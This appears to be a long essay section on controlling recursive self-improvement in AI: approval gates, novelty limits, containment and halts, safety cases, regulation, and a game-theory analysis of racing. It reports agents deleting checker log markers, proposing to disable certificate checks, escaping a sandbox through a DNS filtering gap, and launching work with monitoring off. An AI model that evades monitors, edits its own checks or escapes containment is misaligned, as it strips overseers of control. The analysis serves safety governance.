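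In 2013, Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson, Bas Steunebrink and colleagues built a prototype of what they called bounded recursive self-improvement. Their program starts from a small hand-written seed. As it works, it keeps forming small models of what causes what and drops those that predict badly. It is allowed to improve itself in this way after it leaves the laboratory, but only within boundaries its designers set. The prototype learned to take part in spoken interviews by watching people hold them. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber later argued that people could teach such a system as they would a pupil, since it changes in small steps and they can examine its understanding along the way. The prototype is evidence for this approach, but only from a single task far below the level of today's models. Limiting a system to small steps also rules out the larger redesigns that have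 produced much of the progress in AI.

Developers of language-model agents can apply a simpler version by letting an agent edit its notes and tools while keeping the monitor, the logs, the safety tests and the means of stopping it in accounts it can't reach. This separation matters because, as Pu and colleagues point out, a system that can revise its own auditing or rollback procedures can weaken the oversight of every later change. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent, for example, was able to delete the log markers its checker relied on because they were in the part it could edit.

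### One change at an approval gate

People can require separate approval of each change within the editable part. This is the natural remedy for the fear that self-improvement will outrun checking, and software engineers already use it. The impossibility proofs also don't apply if any change that can't be verified may be refused, because the check then doesn't have to work for every possible program.

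Pu and colleagues divide an improvement into four stages: diagnosing a limitation, generating proposals, evaluating them and implementing the accepted one. The Hyperagents experiment with website certificates suggests a realistic example, though the numbers here are invented. A coding agent fails 12 of 60 tasks. Its logs show that the practice servers issue their own security certificates, which the agent's code rightly rejects. The agent proposes a standing instruction to skip certificate checks.

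The gate runs the changed agent in a sandbox, where it completes 59 tasks, up from 48. The gate then runs 20 security tests that the agent cannot see or edit. The check should stay on in all of them. The old version keeps the check on in all 20 tests, but the new version does so in only three, so the gate rejects the proposal and returns the reason.

The agent proposes another change, which would skip the check only for servers on a list that a staff member maintains. With this change, the agent solves 58 tasks and passes all 20 security tests. A reviewer reads the four-line change and approves it for a tenth of the agent's work. The gate saves the previous version.

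A month later the company gives up one of the addresses on the list, and another firm takes it over. The monitor reports that the agent has contacted an outside machine without checking its certificate. Staff restore the saved version, but in the meantime the agent has stored two new skills and accepted a further change that relies on the list, so they also have to find and retest all three. In the real experiment, the insecure habit persisted through further evolution on a clean benchmark, so continuing with better tasks would not have been enough.

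The work of reviewing grows with the number of proposals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and the gate catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest. It accepts 933 changes, two of them harmful, and rejects 49 real improvements. At two hours each, the reviews take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. Judging changes one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. Fifty accepted changes form 1,225 pairs, so the gate has to test the whole system each time, not just the new part.

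The best evidence that gates work is still Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study of permission checks, where people could define exactly which actions were permitted. But a reviewer can't assess a change to a language model's weights by reading a few lines of text.

### Limiting novelty

Researchers who regard open-ended systems as unpredictable by design can also limit how far a search may stray. Each way of doing so gives up some discoveries, as expected from Sheth and colleagues' trade-off between speed, novelty and safety.

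Constrained exploration rejects candidates outside a permitted region before anyone runs them. Even a region that looks wide can exclude very good candidates. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a now famous 37th move, which it estimated a human would have played with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A rule that allowed only moves with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 would have excluded it. There was no reason for such a rule in Go, but there would be in a search for new viruses, because some of the excluded candidates could kill people.

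A complexity budget caps the size of each artifact, or how much it may differ from the one before. It keeps each product short enough for people to read, and it loses whatever can't be made short. A limit on each step also does little to limit the total. A program of 100 lines that may grow by 10 per cent per version can reach

100 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 11,700 lines

after 50 versions. It makes more sense to measure the distance from the last version that people fully understood, and to reset the budget only when they have understood a newer one. Even then, a short program can hide a hard question, as the few lines that test Goldbach's conjecture do.

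A sensible limit on how fast a system may proceed would apply to results that nobody can check mechanically, such as a new drug or a new training method. The strictest rule would let a system continue only as fast as people understand what it has produced, and it would have prevented OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Pistillo and colleagues report that around 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. Because a machine had verified the proof, readers needed to trust only the statement of the theorem and the checker.

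There is little direct evidence on any of these limits. The Core War experiments showed that changing the selection rule can reliably alter the course of a search, but they were not designed to keep anything dangerous out.

### Limiting the damage

Defenders of ordinary engineering focus mostly on limiting the damage a failure can cause. OpenAI had to test this approach publicly after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026, it adopted a rule for suspicious training runs and evaluations. As Fortune (2026) describes it, monitors had to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they had to pause the run.

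On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the run quickly, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Under the August rule, it should have stopped about half an hour after the alarm. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an automatic shutdown failed and someone eventually stopped the run by hand.

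OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and blocked the route at two independent layers. Instead of resuming training of the model involved, it planned a new run with better alignment training. The pause lasted 11 days, about 8 per cent of the 4.5 months that software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. The lasting burden is greater, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing power for monitoring during development at 20 per cent and forecasts slower releases.

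In November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Classifiers here are programs that judge requests or actions and block dangerous ones.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
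|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and research in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and by organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, three barriers surround a model: a sandbox that restricts its permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. If a monitor finds that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. A central "Control Room" can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher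 forgot to write a stop function. If the Control Room breaks down, the models it governs stop. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but otherwise the models would keep running with no way to stop them.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. If detection takes 15 minutes, as it did in September, and staff use their full 30 minutes to decide, the agent can keep acting for more than 45 minutes. The automatic stop doesn't wait for staff to decide, which cuts this to a little over 15 minutes. Neither kind of stop can undo what the agent has already sent out, such as harmful software that other people have installed. Unannounced drills would be better evidence than a stated maximum, since the August rule also looked adequate until staff needed it.

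Monitoring also has gaps. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring". Monitors that block actions mostly block one action at a time, so an agent can still look for another way to do the same thing.

Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before someone notices it, but each stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of showing it at least once, and a trial of 300,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that the trial resembles later use, which is a familiar weakness of testing. Earlier stages are also not always safer. Research comes first, yet research models have not finished their safety training, and researchers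 sometimes run them in far larger groups than any customer would. Internal deployment then gives a model access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, a step that OpenAI regards as a large change in risk.

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that such measures together make a system safe enough for a stated use. Regulators have long required safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. For OpenAI's training environment, the main claim might be that no agent can reach the internet, which would depend on smaller claims about the sandbox, the network boundary and the DNS filter. The September incident refuted the claim about the filter, and a written case would have shown immediately which conclusions no longer had support. OpenAI applies the same principle when it holds back a model or stops training because the evidence falls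 short of its standard.

Safety cases fail when their writers look only for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI company with commercial reasons to release a model faces the same temptation to look only for supporting evidence. Paying outsiders to find weak steps in the argument would help more than writing a longer document.

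### Rules from outside

Companies also have reasons to relax their own limits, so many people who fear runaway self-improvement want governments to set the limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that they "could be close to automating AI research" (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026), but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

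In September a group of national leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published. Its first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States or China. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The text doesn't mention recursive self-improvement, although people sometimes count the document among the calls to limit it.

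Two responses did call for a limit. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), signed by a coalition of civil-society groups, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely" and to agree on a common threshold that independent experts verify. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) makes a similar demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and cites the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in support. Brakel also wants investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

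A threshold for stronger safeguards has to separate dangerous self-improvement from ordinary work with AI tools. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines which arrangements call for such safeguards. A threshold based on the pace of progress would be hard to enforce. If the law required extra safeguards once AI had doubled a company's rate of progress, even well-informed inspectors couldn't tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR's estimate for the company was so uncertain. A threshold based on what AI agents are permitted to do is easier to check. An inspector can establish whether agents may start a large training run without human approval, although a company could keep the approval step and approve runs without considering them.

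Setting better thresholds requires better data. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard indicators to governments and auditors, including the share of research that AI produces, the pace of algorithmic progress, and how the company divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Pistillo and colleagues would add how much computing power agents may use at their own discretion, and a list of decisions that the company will never delegate, such as starting large training runs or shutting down agents. They doubt that voluntary access will be enough. During METR's study of Anthropic, a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped midway.

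Chan and colleagues also suggest ways for governments to steer AI development. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, require air-gapped networks (ones with no outside connection) for some automated research, and prepare to pause particular workloads in data centres. They could also place inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. These measures could delay the benefits of AI, and a government could abuse them by slowing every company except one it favoured. Reporting is less open to such abuse, which is a good reason to start with it.

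### When starting first is a Prisoner's Dilemma

How much outside enforcement is necessary depends on what companies would do without it. Conitzer's two-player game helps to answer this. With a benefit of 1 for starting, expected damage r to both players and risks that add up, one player's payoffs are as follows:

| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
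| Hold back | −r | 0 |

At r = 0.75, a player who starts gets −0.5 instead of −0.75 if the other also starts, and 0.25 instead of 0 if the other holds back. Each player therefore starts and both get −0.5, though both would get 0 if neither started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

Conitzer thinks that the risks probably add up only in part. His model extends easily to that case. Let k be the share of r that a second starter adds, so that the damage to each player is (1 + k)r if both start. Starting alone then changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, and joining a player who has already started changes it by 1 − kr. With k at 0.5, this gives four ranges:

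| Damage r | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Both start and both gain |
| 0.67 to 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1 to 2 | Each should do what the other does |
| Above 2 | Neither starts |

In general, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if r lies between 1/(1 + k) and 1, a range that vanishes when k is zero. When r lies between 1 and 1/k, the game is a Stag Hunt. Conitzer's flammable house is an example.

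The difference matters to a company thinking of starting first. In a Stag Hunt, if the company starts, the rival follows and both lose. The rival has no reason to start if the company visibly holds back, so reliable verification could be enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival gains by starting whatever the company does, so an agreement also needs penalties. With fully additive risks and r at 0.75, any penalty above 0.25 would remove the temptation to start.

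Real companies don't know r and may disagree about it. One that believes r is 0.3 will start even if its rival is sure that r is 3. The model also leaves out the fear of falling permanently behind, which makes joining a rival more attractive. Companies may also find it hard to agree on restraint. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and that this has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

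### Measures that every view can support

Some measures make sense whatever someone believes about prediction and control, while others follow only from a particular view.

| Measure | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|
| Isolation, monitoring and a tested halt | That failures happen |
| Saved versions and the ability to restore them | That some changes turn out badly |
| Reports of incidents and of research automation | That outsiders need facts to judge the risk |
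| Separate approval of each change | That tests or reviewers can recognise a bad change |
| Limits on novelty | That unfamiliar products are a danger in themselves |
| A limit on recursive self-improvement | That progress could outrun review |
| Release on the basis of measured failure rates | That tests resemble real use closely enough |
| A permanent ban on general superintelligence | That no achievable level of safety would be enough |

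The first three have support from all sides, for different reasons. Yampolskiy can accept a tested halt as a way to make AI safer, though never safe. Researchers who want open-ended discovery can run bolder searches behind a strong boundary. People who fear runaway improvement would have more time to respond with the same halt, and Narayanan and Kapoor can see it as ordinary good practice. All these groups could still disagree about how much to spend on it.

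The sharpest conflict is over when to go ahead. Many engineers might accept a temporary limit on recursive self-improvement if it came with a measurable test for lifting it, such as a year of unannounced drills in which every halt worked and independent reviewers caught nearly all planted faults. Anyone who requires certainty would reject any such test, because a system could pass it and still fail later.
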